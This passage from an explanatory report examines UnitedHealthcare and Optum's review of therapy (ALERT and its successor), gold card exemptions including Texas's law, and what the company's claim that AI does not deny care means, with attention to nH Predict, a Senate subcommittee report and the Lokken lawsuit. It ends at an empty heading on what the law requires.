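The legal case against ALERT rested on the Mental Health Parity and Addiction Equity Act of 2008. The act lets insurers review therapy but forbids them to restrict mental health care more tightly than medical care, either in the plan's written terms or in how they apply them.

The California Department of Managed Health Care interviewed Optum staff about ALERT in January 2017 and published its findings in *Focused Survey of Mental Health Parity and Addiction Equity Act Implementation* (2018). The staff described ALERT as a "patient advocacy system" that identified risks and led to a conversation with the clinician. They said it did not issue denials, but agreed that a case that failed the criteria would go to peer review, which could lead to a denial. They also admitted that the company was in effect using claims to decide whether care was justified.

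The California Department of Managed Health Care then asked whether anything similar existed for medical care. Staff said the company used medical claims to find patients who had missed preventive care or might need more help, but not to review whether treatment should continue. In the files the department examined, medical groups had automatically approved eight of 14 medical office visits. None of the six mental health visits was approved automatically, and five had involved ALERT. These samples are small, but the interviews were consistent with them. The department concluded that the company reviewed outpatient mental health care more strictly than medical care.

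In Massachusetts, the attorney general restricted ALERT without banning it. One of the office's agreements was with AllWays Health Partners, an insurer that had hired Optum to manage its mental health benefits in 2019. The violations alleged in the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* concern AllWays and its previous contractor, and AllWays denied them. The agreement is still useful because it sets out in detail how Optum could go on using ALERT:

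- AllWays and Optum may not deny routine outpatient therapy for any reason except fraud or abuse.
- At the first contact, Optum must tell therapists that they can answer in writing instead of by phone.
- Optum may not suggest that a review could end in a denial.
- After a review, it must leave that patient's therapy alone for at least six months.

The agreement defines ALERT as any such process "however named", so Optum could not escape these conditions by renaming the program.

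The largest case ended in August 2021, when New York and the Labor Department sued United and settled on the same day. They alleged that ALERT was broader and more aggressive than United's checks on comparable medical care, where it used outlier management for only a few services. New York also alleged that United misled members by not telling them that the program's purpose was to find therapy to change or end.

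The U.S. Department of Labor's *United Behavioral Health, United Healthcare Insurance Co. plans to pay $15.6M* reports $13.6 million for members and about $2.1 million in penalties. Most of the total was $10 million for members whose out-of-network therapy by psychologists and counselors had been paid at lower rates. The law firm Manatt's *Mental Health Parity Update* lists $3.6 million for members affected by ALERT and $1,025,000 in related penalties.

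The Kennedy Forum's *A Breakdown of UnitedHealthcare’s Recent Parity Settlements* quotes the regulators' joint statement, which refers to 20,000 New Yorkers whom United had "unlawfully denied coverage". But Becker's *New York attorney general awards $13.6M to consumers denied mental healthcare coverage* reports that the more than 20,000 New Yorkers who received money had faced either denials or reduced payments, so the number who lost coverage for therapy because of ALERT was probably smaller.

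United denied the allegations and settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on whether ALERT was legal. The company agreed that ALERT would no longer lead to coverage denials for members of self-funded employer plans nationwide or for the New York members covered by the settlement. In New York, it also agreed to stop using ALERT to contact therapists in order to limit care. But the settlement allowed United to set up a different review program that could lead to denials. For the New York members, it had to wait until 2023 and notify the attorney general first, as Manatt explains.

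According to ProPublica, the regulators did not specifically address whether the denials met medical guidelines. They had little reason to under parity law, which concerns unequal treatment of mental health and medical care. This limits how far the case applies to Noel's plan, because a cardiologist could not use parity law to object to a similar program for echocardiograms. If UnitedHealthcare now watches for outliers throughout medical care, it could find it easier to defend watching therapists, since it would be treating the two kinds of care more alike.

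### The program that followed

Optum now runs a program called Outpatient Care Engagement. ProPublica describes it as ALERT under a new name because ALERT's former director oversees it, the script is nearly the same, and the calls come from the same phone number. The program flags up to 10% of cases. More than 50 care advocates conduct thousands of reviews a month, mostly in plans that the earlier settlements did not cover.

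Optum (2024) replied that the program is "separate and distinct" from ALERT, which it had discontinued, and that it complies with parity law. Its spokesperson didn't explain to ProPublica why a recent company manual showed ALERT still operating in Louisiana. Optum divides the new program into two parts. In Collaboration, staff discuss complex cases with therapists, who may decline to take part, and the company does not review medical necessity or deny coverage. In Utilization Management, it looks for outliers among "non-routine" services and reviews whether they are medically necessary.

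Internal records that ProPublica obtained show that Optum doesn't always keep to this division. Doing so would answer much of the criticism of ALERT. Optum also reviews the medical necessity of routine therapy for people with both Medicare and Medicaid in about 18 states and Washington, D.C., according to the records. Federal parity law doesn't apply to those plans. The records also list about 20 states where Optum reviews psychological testing and a common autism therapy for Medicaid patients.

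Optum has continued to expand and promote the program. In 2025 it advertised Outpatient Care Engagement to Indiana providers as a way to streamline care, according to an Optum news list (2025). That August it rewrote the program's section in its California manual, adding details on both parts. Federal regulators have continued to examine UnitedHealthcare's compliance with parity law, but CMS's *Final Determination Letter* (2026) to its Texas company concerns how much that company pays providers.

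### Help, pressure and denial

Whether a call is help or pressure depends largely on what happens if the provider says no. A spokesperson for Tennessee's Medicaid program told ProPublica that therapists who declined to talk with Optum faced "no adverse consequences". But therapists may not realize they have a choice. Optum told Medicaid providers in Minnesota, in a notice with a heading that began "Action required", that a specialist would contact them unless they indicated otherwise.

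Jordan Bracht, a therapist in Oklahoma, saw two patients with dissociative identity disorder twice a week. Both had combined Medicare and Medicaid coverage, under which Optum can refuse to pay for routine therapy. A care advocate left Bracht a message saying that if she did not reply within a week, the case would go to peer review for a decision based on the available information. Bracht told ProPublica that the reviewers pushed for a date when therapy would end, although many of her clients were suicidal and would need to go to the hospital if she cut back.

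A call can also lead to more severe measures for reasons largely unrelated to the original flag. In 2022 a reviewer told Chanelle Henderson, who runs a practice in Virginia, that the software had flagged it for long sessions. Henderson explained that the practice specialized in trauma, which takes longer to treat. A good peer group would have allowed for this legitimate specialization. The reviewer then asked about other patients and found that one saw a therapist whom Henderson supervised. United did not cover supervised therapists at practices with fewer than 12 therapists, and Henderson's had eight.

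After a flag and a call, United audited the whole practice, covering the previous two years, and demanded about $20,000 back. The owners hired a billing specialist, sent in hundreds of pages of notes, and pointed out that United had changed its policy during the audit to allow supervision at smaller practices. United eventually halved its demand, but the practice still had to pay about $10,000. This is the owners' account; United did not respond directly to ProPublica's questions about the case.

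After contacting outliers, UnitedHealthcare could truthfully report that it denied no care, even if patients received less of it. Therapists who want to avoid calls like these can see patients less often or keep sessions short, which leaves the insurer nothing to deny. In ProPublica's *Why I Left the Network*, therapists describe insurers pressing them to limit sessions to 45 minutes even when patients needed longer. They also describe patients whose depression or panic attacks got worse.

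Less care is sometimes the right result, as with quetiapine. Medicare's letters also put pressure on doctors, and may have worked partly by telling them they were under review. But CMS chose a drug with known dangers for many of the people taking it, and researchers measured what happened to the patients. ALERT flagged therapy largely for its frequency or length, and its staff had a target for how many cases should end in a change or a referral. By 2024 Optum had a target of 160 reviews per employee, which is less worrying than a target for results but still encourages staff to keep calls short.

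UnitedHealthcare could adopt some of the Massachusetts conditions for its new calls to doctors. It could tell a cardiologist at the start whether the call is voluntary and whether it can affect payment, and accept a written answer. The six-month pause would also help, because a heart-failure clinic that the software compares with the wrong peers will look just as unusual next quarter, and its staff may otherwise have to explain the same patients again.

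## Exempting providers with a good record

Software that looks for outliers flags providers only when their billing stands out. Under a gold card program, all providers instead start out needing approval, and those whose past requests the insurer nearly always approved earn an exemption. The exemption depends on the insurer's own decisions rather than a comparison with peers, so a heart-failure clinic that orders an unusual number of scans can qualify as long as the insurer approved them.

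### UnitedHealthcare's national program

UnitedHealthcare started its national gold card program on 1 October 2024. It assesses each practice or medical group as a whole, identified by its tax number, and groups don't need to apply. Under the rules that UnitedHealthcare (2025) published, a group has to meet these conditions:

- It belongs to the network of at least one kind of UnitedHealthcare plan.
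- It sent at least 10 requests for codes in the program in each of two consecutive years.
- The company approved at least 92.0% of those requests in each year, counting any that succeeded on appeal.

The company pools requests from its employer, exchange, Medicare Advantage and Medicaid plans. The years run from April to March, so the gold cards that took effect on 1 October 2026 depend on requests from April 2024 to March 2026, according to UnitedHealthcare's *Gold Card program Frequently asked questions* (2025).

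A gold card covers everyone who practices under the group's tax number, so a doctor's exemption depends on the group's overall record rather than the doctor's own. A doctor who works for two groups may be exempt at one and not at the other.

In May 2026 UnitedHealthcare (2026) listed 304 codes in the program. About two-thirds are for imaging, mostly CT, MRI and nuclear scans. The others include pacemakers, psychological testing and newborn circumcision. The list includes stress echocardiograms but not the ordinary echocardiogram (code 93306), so a cardiologist with a gold card would still have to request approval for an ordinary one.

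The list used to be longer, with an earlier company page giving UnitedHealthcare's total as 514 codes. In January 2026 the company removed codes that no group had used, and in May it removed some that no longer required prior authorization. A gold card becomes less valuable as the company drops more requirements for everyone. Small groups may also find it harder to earn one, because they have fewer eligible requests to count toward the minimum of 10.

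Groups with a gold card still have to notify UnitedHealthcare before each listed service, through the same portal they would use for a prior authorization request. They don't send clinical records, and they get a confirmation number immediately instead of waiting for a decision. If they forget to give notice, UnitedHealthcare won't pay the claim.

UnitedHealthcare reassesses each group every year. A group can lose its status if it no longer meets the conditions, has patient safety problems, or answers requests for information late. The company may also monitor a group by asking for medical records. A group that disagrees with a decision has 30 days to ask the company for a review.

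The published rules don't explain how the company calculates next year's approval rate for a group with a gold card. The group no longer sends requests for the listed codes, so there are no approvals or refusals to count. If the company counts notifications as approvals, a group could hardly lose its gold card for ordering unnecessary scans. If it checks a sample of medical records instead, it has not published how many it checks or how many a group may fail.

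### How a good practice can miss 92%

The 92% threshold is close to the company's average approval rate, so a provider with a roughly average record can meet it. In Colorado, for example, UnitedHealthcare fully approved 91.5% of medical requests in its commercial plans in 2024 (UnitedHealthcare, 2025). Counting the 48 refusals it reversed on appeal as approvals brings the rate to 92.1%.

For a small group, luck matters a great deal. Suppose the company would approve 94% of a group's requests in the long run, and that each decision is independent of the others. If the group sends 20 requests a year, 92% of them is 18.4, so it needs 19 approvals and can afford only one refusal. The chance of at most one refusal is:

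0.94²⁰ + 20 × 0.06 × 0.94¹⁹ ≈ 0.29 + 0.37 = 0.66

The group therefore misses the threshold in about 34% of years. It has to pass two years in a row, and the chance of that is 0.66 × 0.66, or about 44%. A group with 500 requests a year can have 40 refused and still pass. It would average 30, so it rarely misses.

| Requests a year | Refusals allowed | Chance of missing 92% in one year | Chance of missing it in at least one of two years |
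|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 46% | 71% |
| 20 | 1 | 34% | 56% |
| 500 | 40 | 2.8% | 5.5% |

All three groups are equally good. Luck also helps some weaker groups. A group with a true approval rate of 90% and 20 requests a year would earn a gold card about 15% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a group with the same rate and 500 requests. Small practices look extreme in outlier scores for the same reason.

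Real refusals are probably not independent, since one doctor may make the same mistake repeatedly, and that would make small groups' results even more erratic. But a group can improve its rate by appealing. If it has two refusals in 20 requests, one successful appeal could let it keep its gold card, which gives it a reason to contest a refusal it would otherwise have accepted.

### The claim that care did not change

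UnitedHealthcare has publicized how fast the program is growing but not how many groups are in it. Joe Clark, the finance chief of its commercial business, said in April 2026 that the number of qualifying groups had risen by more than 40% during 2025, according to *‘We want to be known as your best partner’*. UnitedHealthcare now says the number has risen 80% since the program began, which could mean a rise from 100 groups to 180 or from 10,000 to 18,000.

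Clark also said that prior authorizations had "just plummet[ed]" for these groups and that "we haven't seen any difference in care". The fall in requests is unsurprising because notifications replaced them. The company has elsewhere put the average reduction at 30%, which suggests most of these groups' requests were for services outside the program.

Clark gave no figures for his statement about care and didn't explain what the company had measured, which could have been the number of scans per patient, the share of scans that met guidelines, or patients' health. The company's page on the program reports only a survey, in which 94% of respondents were satisfied overall and 94% agreed that the program had reduced administrative work. The company surveyed its "most active" gold card users, who are likely to be the happiest, and asked them about the program rather than their patients.

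Clark may well be right. If an insurer approved nearly all of a group's requests, its refusals can't have changed the group's care much. But approval rates don't include the requests that prior authorization deters, and a group that no longer has to justify its scans might order more of them.

UnitedHealthcare could use its own data to test this by comparing scans per patient at groups just above and just below the 92% cutoff, before and after the gold cards took effect. Luck largely determines which side of the cutoff a small group lands on, so the comparison would be almost as good as a randomized trial. But even a reassuring result would apply only to groups with a fairly good record, while the October 2026 cut dropped requirements for every provider.

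### The endoscopy dispute

UnitedHealthcare first offered gold cards to gastroenterologists as part of a compromise. In March 2023 it announced that, from 1 June, many of its commercial plans would require prior authorization for 61 codes for endoscopy, in which a doctor examines the digestive tract with a small camera. The requirement exempted screening colonoscopies but included those that investigate symptoms or follow up on earlier polyps. It would have affected nearly half of all gastrointestinal endoscopy services, according to the American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *GI Societies Ask UnitedHealthcare to Halt Endoscopy Prior Authorization Program*. In the same month, the company promised its 2023 cut of nearly 20% in prior authorization.

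The company justified the plan by citing studies that showed overuse of these procedures "in certain situations", according to Healio's *UnitedHealthcare’s prior authorization request for GI endoscopy will spur ‘delays in care’* (2023). It also said complications had led to nearly 2,500 hospital admissions and 6,000 emergency visits within 30 days of a procedure, Axios' *UnitedHealth backs off contentious prior authorization plan* reports. These figures show that endoscopies carry risks, but they don't measure how many were unnecessary, and they are hard to interpret without the total number of procedures. Doctors replied that the procedures were underused, particularly among patients at higher risk of cancer after polyp removal.

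Three medical societies say they asked UnitedHealthcare for its data on overuse and that it declined to share them. The American Gastroenterological Association (2023) wrote to UnitedHealthcare in August of that year that, despite multiple requests, the company had not provided any code-by-code figures on overuse or variation among its members. The association was asking for totals that would not identify patients, so privacy would have been a weak reason to refuse.

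The endoscopy society was also worried about AI. Bruce Hennessy, who chaired its policy committee, argued that AI made it very easy for insurers to require approval even for low-cost tests. Three years later, Noel presented AI as a way to require approval less often. Both could be right, because automation makes checking cheaper both before and after care.

More than 175 physician groups, patient organizations and others opposed the plan, and UnitedHealthcare withdrew it the day before it was due to start. The company replaced it with advance notification, which the American Hospital Association describes in *After Discussions with AHA, UnitedHealthcare Alters GI Policy to Preempt Care Delays* (2023). Doctors would send the diagnosis, the planned procedure and sometimes further clinical details. A gastroenterologist working for the insurer would compare these with guidelines, then contact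 and educate doctors who departed from them. The company would not deny any care, and would use the data to award gold cards from 2024. Contacting individual doctors resembles what Noel proposed in 2026, except that the company still wanted paperwork on every patient.

The societies were not satisfied. Some large practices told the American Gastroenterological Association that the notifications took five to seven minutes per patient, and others said the notifications increased the workload by 25% to 35%. Many practices didn't take part, and many that did had received no follow-up request for records. The American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, in *UHC Launches Prior Notification Program for Endoscopy Services* (2023), accused the company of "coercive tactics" because it was asking doctors for data without telling them what would earn a gold card. The society suspected that the company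 would later use the data to justify prior authorization.

The data seem to have led to neither prior authorization nor gold cards. The American College of Gastroenterology's *What you need to know about UnitedHealthcare's national gold card program* (2024) found that the program's initial code list included imaging for digestive diseases but no gastrointestinal procedures. The May 2026 list has no codes for colonoscopy or upper endoscopy either. Leslie Narramore, who directs regulatory affairs at the American Gastroenterological Association, said in 2026 that the association had not found any gastroenterologists who got "the elusive Gold Card through that pathway".

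The pathway was awkward from the start because the company could not refuse a notification, so it could not calculate an approval rate from notifications. A gastroenterology group could still earn a gold card with its requests for abdominal CT scans, but the card would not have covered endoscopies.

On 1 October 2026, UnitedHealthcare stopped asking for advance notice of GI endoscopies in its commercial plans and in Oxford plans in New York and Connecticut. It dropped its reviews of where endoscopies take place on the same day. The company's *GI endoscopy advance notification ends Oct. 1* (2026) gives simpler access to care as the reason and mentions no findings from three years of data on overuse.

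Narramore called the change "a significant win" because the commercial list of dropped codes includes the procedures that gastroenterologists do most often, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *UnitedHealthcare to end GI endoscopy advance notification, site-of-service reviews*. She expects some practices to keep asking for advance decisions to be sure of payment.

Including these codes makes the 30% cut look somewhat bigger than it was. For many diagnostic colonoscopies, UnitedHealthcare removed only a notification that could not lead to a denial, because in 2023 it had already dropped its plan to require full prior authorization. Practices that sent the notifications will still save time, since they had described the paperwork as much the same as for full prior authorization.

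### Texas's gold card law

Texas required insurers to offer gold cards two years before UnitedHealthcare launched its national program. Under a 2021 law, if an insurer approves at least 90% of a doctor's requests for a particular service, the doctor no longer needs its approval for that service. The first exemptions were due in October 2022. They apply to state-regulated plans, so they don't help patients in Medicaid or most self-funded employer plans.

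While a Texas doctor's exemption is in effect, the insurer cannot refuse payment for an exempted service on grounds of medical necessity unless the doctor materially misrepresented the service or failed to perform it. Dropping prior authorization does not give doctors this protection, so a Texas doctor with an exemption for MRI scans is safer from later refusals than a doctor elsewhere whose insurer has stopped requiring approval for them.

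Very few doctors benefited at first. *Texas' "Goldcarding" law* (Bowden, 2023) presents a January 2023 survey by the state's insurance department. An insurer had to evaluate a doctor only if it had received at least five requests for the same service within six months. On average, only 4% of providers met that threshold for even one service, and 3% received an exemption. About three-quarters of the providers evaluated passed, so the main obstacle was having too few requests.

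If a doctor sends 120 requests a year for patients in state-regulated plans, spread evenly over ten services and three insurers, each insurer receives two requests for each service in six months, which is too few. The doctor might have an excellent record and never hear from any of them. This may be what happened to William Gilmer, a Houston neurologist who complained in the Texas Medical Association's *Shielding the Gold Card Law* that no insurer had contacted his practice about gold card status.

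Bowden listed four changes that could increase the law's effect: a 12-month evaluation period, broader categories of service, a minimum below five requests, and a count that includes requests from all of an insurer's affiliated plans. A bill to amend the law failed in 2023. In 2025 the legislature adopted the 12-month period and the count across affiliated plans but wrote the five-request minimum into the law, according to the Texas Medical Association's *2025 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2025) and the Texas Department of Insurance.

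| | UnitedHealthcare's national program | Texas before September 2025 | Texas since September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who earns the exemption | a whole group | one provider | one provider |
| What it covers | all codes in the program | one service | one service |
| Approval rate | 92% in each of two years | 90% | 90% |
| Evaluation period | two years | six months | 12 months |
| Minimum requests | 10 a year in total | 5 for the service | 5 for the service |
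| Requests that count | from all kinds of UnitedHealthcare plan | from state-regulated plans | from all plans of the insurer and its affiliates |

For the doctor with 120 requests, the longer period alone would raise the number per service and insurer from two to four, one short of the minimum. If the doctor sends another 120 requests for patients in the same insurers' Medicare, Medicaid and self-funded plans, the number rises to eight. The insurers then have to evaluate the doctor, but the doctor is exempted for a service only if all eight requests are approved, because seven out of eight is 87.5%, which is below the required approval rate.

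Texas also has a clearer procedure than UnitedHealthcare for ending an exemption. An insurer there reviews a random sample of five to 20 claims and can end the exemption if fewer than 90% of them meet its criteria. In a sample of five, one claim that falls short is enough to fail the review, so a doctor whose care meets the criteria 94% of the time would fail about 27% of such reviews. A doctor who loses an exemption can appeal to an independent reviewer, and since 2025 so can a doctor who is denied one.

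Exemptions appear to be much more common in Colorado, which has a similar law. UnitedHealthcare's *Disclosure Reporting Template for Prior Authorization Exemptions* (2026) reports 37,156 providers there with an exemption or an alternative program, based on their 2024 record. But Colorado's form counts every provider in a practice that earns an exemption, so the number is a poor guide to how many would have qualified individually.

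It is not yet clear how much the amendments have helped in Texas. The state adopted detailed rules for them on 9 November 2026, effective 29 November, according to the Texas Department of Insurance's *Proposed and Adopted Rules for 2026* (2026). Insurers will have to report each year how many doctors in their networks have an exemption and how many exemptions they granted, refused and withdrew. The department proposed a deadline of 1 March, so the first public figures under the new rules could arrive in March 2027.

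## What it means to say that AI does not deny care

Gold cards and outlier flags both affect whose care an insurer examines. Noel's assurance about AI is about the next step, refusing coverage. Quartz reports that the company does not use AI to make decisions to deny care, while ConsumerAffairs reports that AI would not deny claims automatically. The wording may be the reporters' own, but the differences matter for UnitedHealthcare's plan.

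One difference is that Quartz's version refers to care and ConsumerAffairs' version refers to claims. Refusing to approve an echocardiogram in advance denies the patient care, but refusing the bill afterward denies the cardiologist payment. Read strictly, Quartz's version doesn't cover bills and ConsumerAffairs' version doesn't cover prior authorization requests, though people in the industry often call both "claims". As UnitedHealthcare drops approval requirements, a larger share of its refusals will probably come after care, where Quartz's version offers less assurance.

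Making a decision is also different from carrying it out automatically. If software marks a scan as unnecessary and a nurse confirms this with one click, the refusal isn't automatic, because a person took part. But the software may still have made the decision, depending on how much the nurse checked.

### What software can do without refusing anything

Software can affect refusals without issuing them. It can approve simple requests and leave the rest to staff, choose which cases a person reviews, or recommend a refusal to the reviewer. It can predict how long a patient will need care, and the insurer may then treat that prediction as a target. It can also reduce a payment.

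| What the software does | "AI does not make decisions to deny care" | "AI does not deny claims automatically" |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a prior authorization request by itself | Incompatible | Unclear, if "claims" means only bills |
| Refuses a bill by itself | Unclear, since the patient has had the care | Incompatible |
| Approves automatically | Compatible | Compatible |
| Chooses cases for human review | Compatible | Compatible |
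| Recommends a refusal | Depends on how closely the reviewer checks | Compatible |
| Sets a target length of care | Depends on whether staff can depart from it | Compatible |
| Reduces a payment by itself | Compatible, since the patient has had the care | Unclear, if a partial refusal counts |

Suppose UnitedHealthcare receives 1,000 claims for echocardiograms. A model selects 50 of them, and a doctor reads the patients' records and refuses 20. Both versions of the assurance are true, because a doctor made every decision. But if the company would have paid all 1,000 claims unchecked without the model, none of the 20 refusals would have happened. If the company had instead picked 50 claims at random and 5% of all the scans were unnecessary, the doctor would have refused two or three.

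This isn't necessarily bad. If the 20 scans were unnecessary, the model saved the doctor from reading hundreds of records for nothing. But the assurance that AI does not deny care doesn't help anyone find out whether the scans were necessary.

The doctor's judgment may also depend on what the software shows. In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (2026), Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues at Stanford warn of a "toothless human-in-the-loop". When AI gathers and summarizes the evidence, reviewers may start with a preconceived idea of the right answer. Automatic approval carries a milder version of this risk, because a reviewer who knows that software has already cleared the easy cases may be more suspicious of the others. Mello and colleagues nevertheless consider automatic approval a good use of AI, because insurers approve most requests anyway.

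The time a reviewer spends on each case is a rough sign of how much the review is worth. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes a separate lawsuit in which patients allege that the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx that let its doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, Cigna could still have said that doctors made the decisions.

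Mello and colleagues would require insurers to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests. A medical professional would assess complex ones without an AI-generated summary or recommendation to refuse. This is a much stronger promise than either version of Noel's, but it covers only requests for care, so insurers could still use a model to flag claims.

In a 2024 survey of large health insurers in 16 states, which Mello and colleagues cite, 37% used AI for prior authorization and 44% for processing claims. Fewer than a quarter told providers when they had used it. Mello and colleagues doubt that meaningful oversight is possible at an insurer with 1,000 AI tools, a figure they take from a Wall Street Journal article about UnitedHealth.

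### What the Senate subcommittee found

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, provides some of the most detailed evidence on how UnitedHealthcare combines software with human reviewers. It draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents that the staff obtained from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, and mainly covers prior authorization for post-acute care in Medicare Advantage.

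UnitedHealthcare initially refused 8.7% of requests for post-acute care in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its refusal rate for all kinds of care barely changed, from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022. Post-acute care is a small enough share of all requests that its refusal rate can more than double without much effect on the overall rate. So even if UnitedHealthcare's overall refusal rate is stable in 2027, its new use of AI could still have affected refusals for some kinds of care.

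In early 2021 the company tested an "auto authorization model", which sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that staff had to review. The model took into account how often the company refused the service, the potential for fraud and waste, and how much the company would save by not paying someone to review the request.

According to the minutes of an April meeting, initial tests had sped up handling and increased refusals. The extra refusals, according to the minutes, were due to evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. The company committee responsible for such tools tentatively approved the model in May.

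The subcommittee notes that the document does not show the model taking over refusal decisions from clinicians. Clinicians who used the model refused more often. This is similar to the echocardiogram example above, and both versions of the assurance would have been true here. The explanation in the minutes is plausible, but to know whether the software improved decisions overall, the company would also have had to check for missed evidence that favored patients.

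At the April meeting the committee also approved a tool called Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, which points reviewers to the important parts of a patient's records. The minutes describe it as "never a valid source to justify approval or denial", and the doctor or nurse had to verify the evidence. In tests, it cut six to ten minutes from each review. Reviewers could have spent less time searching through faxes or less time reading about the patient.

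The documents don't establish that these tools caused the rise in refusals of post-acute care. They describe the tools as part of prior authorization in general, and the refusal rate for post-acute care had already begun to rise in 2020. The subcommittee calls the figures troubling whether they resulted from technology or human discretion.

In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare employees met to discuss another use of AI in post-acute care. After seeing many appeals and reversals, they wanted to predict which refusals patients would appeal. One employee described the goal as "making the correct decision early in the process". A second meeting, in January 2023, ended with the question of whether machine learning could flag cases that resembled earlier appeals.

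The group also sensibly wanted to collect better clinical information at the start, which would prevent some wrong refusals. But predicting which refusals patients will appeal is different from predicting which are wrong. Suppose the company is about to wrongly refuse care to two patients, one with a daughter who is a lawyer and one who lives alone. A model trained on past appeals might flag only the first, and the company would correct only that decision. The subcommittee suspects that the project worked this way. The emails describe an idea under discussion, so they don't show that the company built such a model.

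In a letter dated 9 October 2025, a year after the report, Blumenthal asked Noel whether it was still company policy that AI could not make "final adverse determinations" for Medicare Advantage members (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2025). This third wording of the assurance is narrow, because an initial refusal that a patient could appeal might not count as final. His other two questions were broader, asking which predictive technologies the company used to evaluate care or payment, and what it had done since October 2024 to stop them from unduly influencing clinicians. Full answers would cover the selection of claims after care, which neither reported version of Noel's assurance addresses.

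### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known dispute over UnitedHealthcare's use of AI concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. It compares the patient with about six million others in a database. NaviHealth, an Optum subsidiary renamed Home & Community Care in 2024, developed the program, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

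Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter writes that UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and the family of another patient sued UnitedHealth Group in November 2023. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care that its Medicare Advantage plans covered. The plaintiffs want to represent everyone who lost benefits this way since November 2019.

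News reports, including InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, often repeat the allegation that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The figure is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and the plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals, 18 reversals and 9,980 refusals that nobody contested. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the rest is likely lower than 90%. It could still be high, because someone recovering from a stroke may be too ill to appeal even a plainly wrong refusal.

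The 0.2% is also surprisingly low, given that patients and doctors appealed about a tenth of UnitedHealthcare's prior authorization refusals in Medicare Advantage in 2025. The two figures may measure different things.

The allegation about targets is more informative. Internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected, and Potter adds that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours. Even if the goal applied to an average over many patients, it would have discouraged staff from extending stays when patients recovered slowly.

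UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls nH Predict a "care support tool" that helps patients and staff plan. According to the memorandum, care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve care but not refuse it. A coordinator who cannot tell whether care is medically necessary refers the case to a medical director, a physician who reviews the patient's clinical information and decides. About 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors work for naviHealth.

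The company's account and much of the plaintiffs' account could both be true. Suppose nH Predict projects a stay of 17 days. On day 16, a coordinator with a target to meet sends the case to a medical director, who ends coverage. A physician made the decision, as the company says, but the projection determined when the physician reviewed the case and may have influenced the decision. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained a document that projects a stay of 16.6 days for a patient in a nursing facility, and the patient's lawyer said that naviHealth refused further coverage on day 17. The patient entered the facility in June 2019, a month before naviHealth began this work for UnitedHealthcare, so another insurer may have been responsible.

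The lawsuit and the Senate figures also concern somewhat different decisions. The Senate's refusal rates count requests for admission to a facility, while the lawsuit is mostly about ending stays already under way. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not decide admissions. But notes to a company presentation from January 2022 describe a coordinator using it to determine the best placement for a patient who was still in the hospital. The company said the document was wrong if it suggested that the algorithm made these decisions.

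### What the court has decided

Judge John Tunheim let part of the case go ahead on 13 February 2025, Clough (2025) reported in *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*. He dismissed several state-law claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two surviving claims are for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts. They depend on the documents describing a member's coverage, in which UnitedHealthcare stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions.

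The case is therefore about a promise much like Noel's, but one the company made in a contract. It won't settle whether insurers in general may use AI this way. A verdict against UnitedHealth would be less of a threat to an insurer that never promised its members that a physician would decide.

UnitedHealth then asked the court to limit the first exchange of evidence to whether the company had used nH Predict in place of physicians in the named patients' cases. The court refused. If it had agreed, the company might have won on that question by showing that a physician had signed each refusal, before the plaintiffs could collect much evidence of what influenced the physicians.

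In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated 9 March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, its expected benefits and whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions. The company also has to produce:

- its policies on nursing facility stays since January 2017, before it used nH Predict
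- projected savings on post-acute care from buying naviHealth
- records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors
- its internal AI Review Board's documents about nH Predict

Elkins did not require disclosure of the program's source code, data or rules, so the plaintiffs may learn more about how staff had to use the projections than about their accuracy. Evidence of how staff had to use them is probably more useful in this case, because the coverage documents promised human decisions rather than accurate software.

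The two sides have since argued about money. According to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), members paid too much for plans that did not provide the promised review. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents customers from challenging a regulator-approved price in court. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) records that Elkins allowed the company to add this defense on 1 September 2026. If the defense succeeds, the plaintiffs could still seek compensation for the broken promises themselves.

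The court has not yet ruled on whether nH Predict replaced physicians' decisions. As of early December 2026, the plaintiffs' deadline for asking it to certify the case as a class action had not passed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set that deadline at 31 December 2026 and required the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because in September Elkins gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and asked both sides to propose changes to the rest of the schedule.

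### What the law requires

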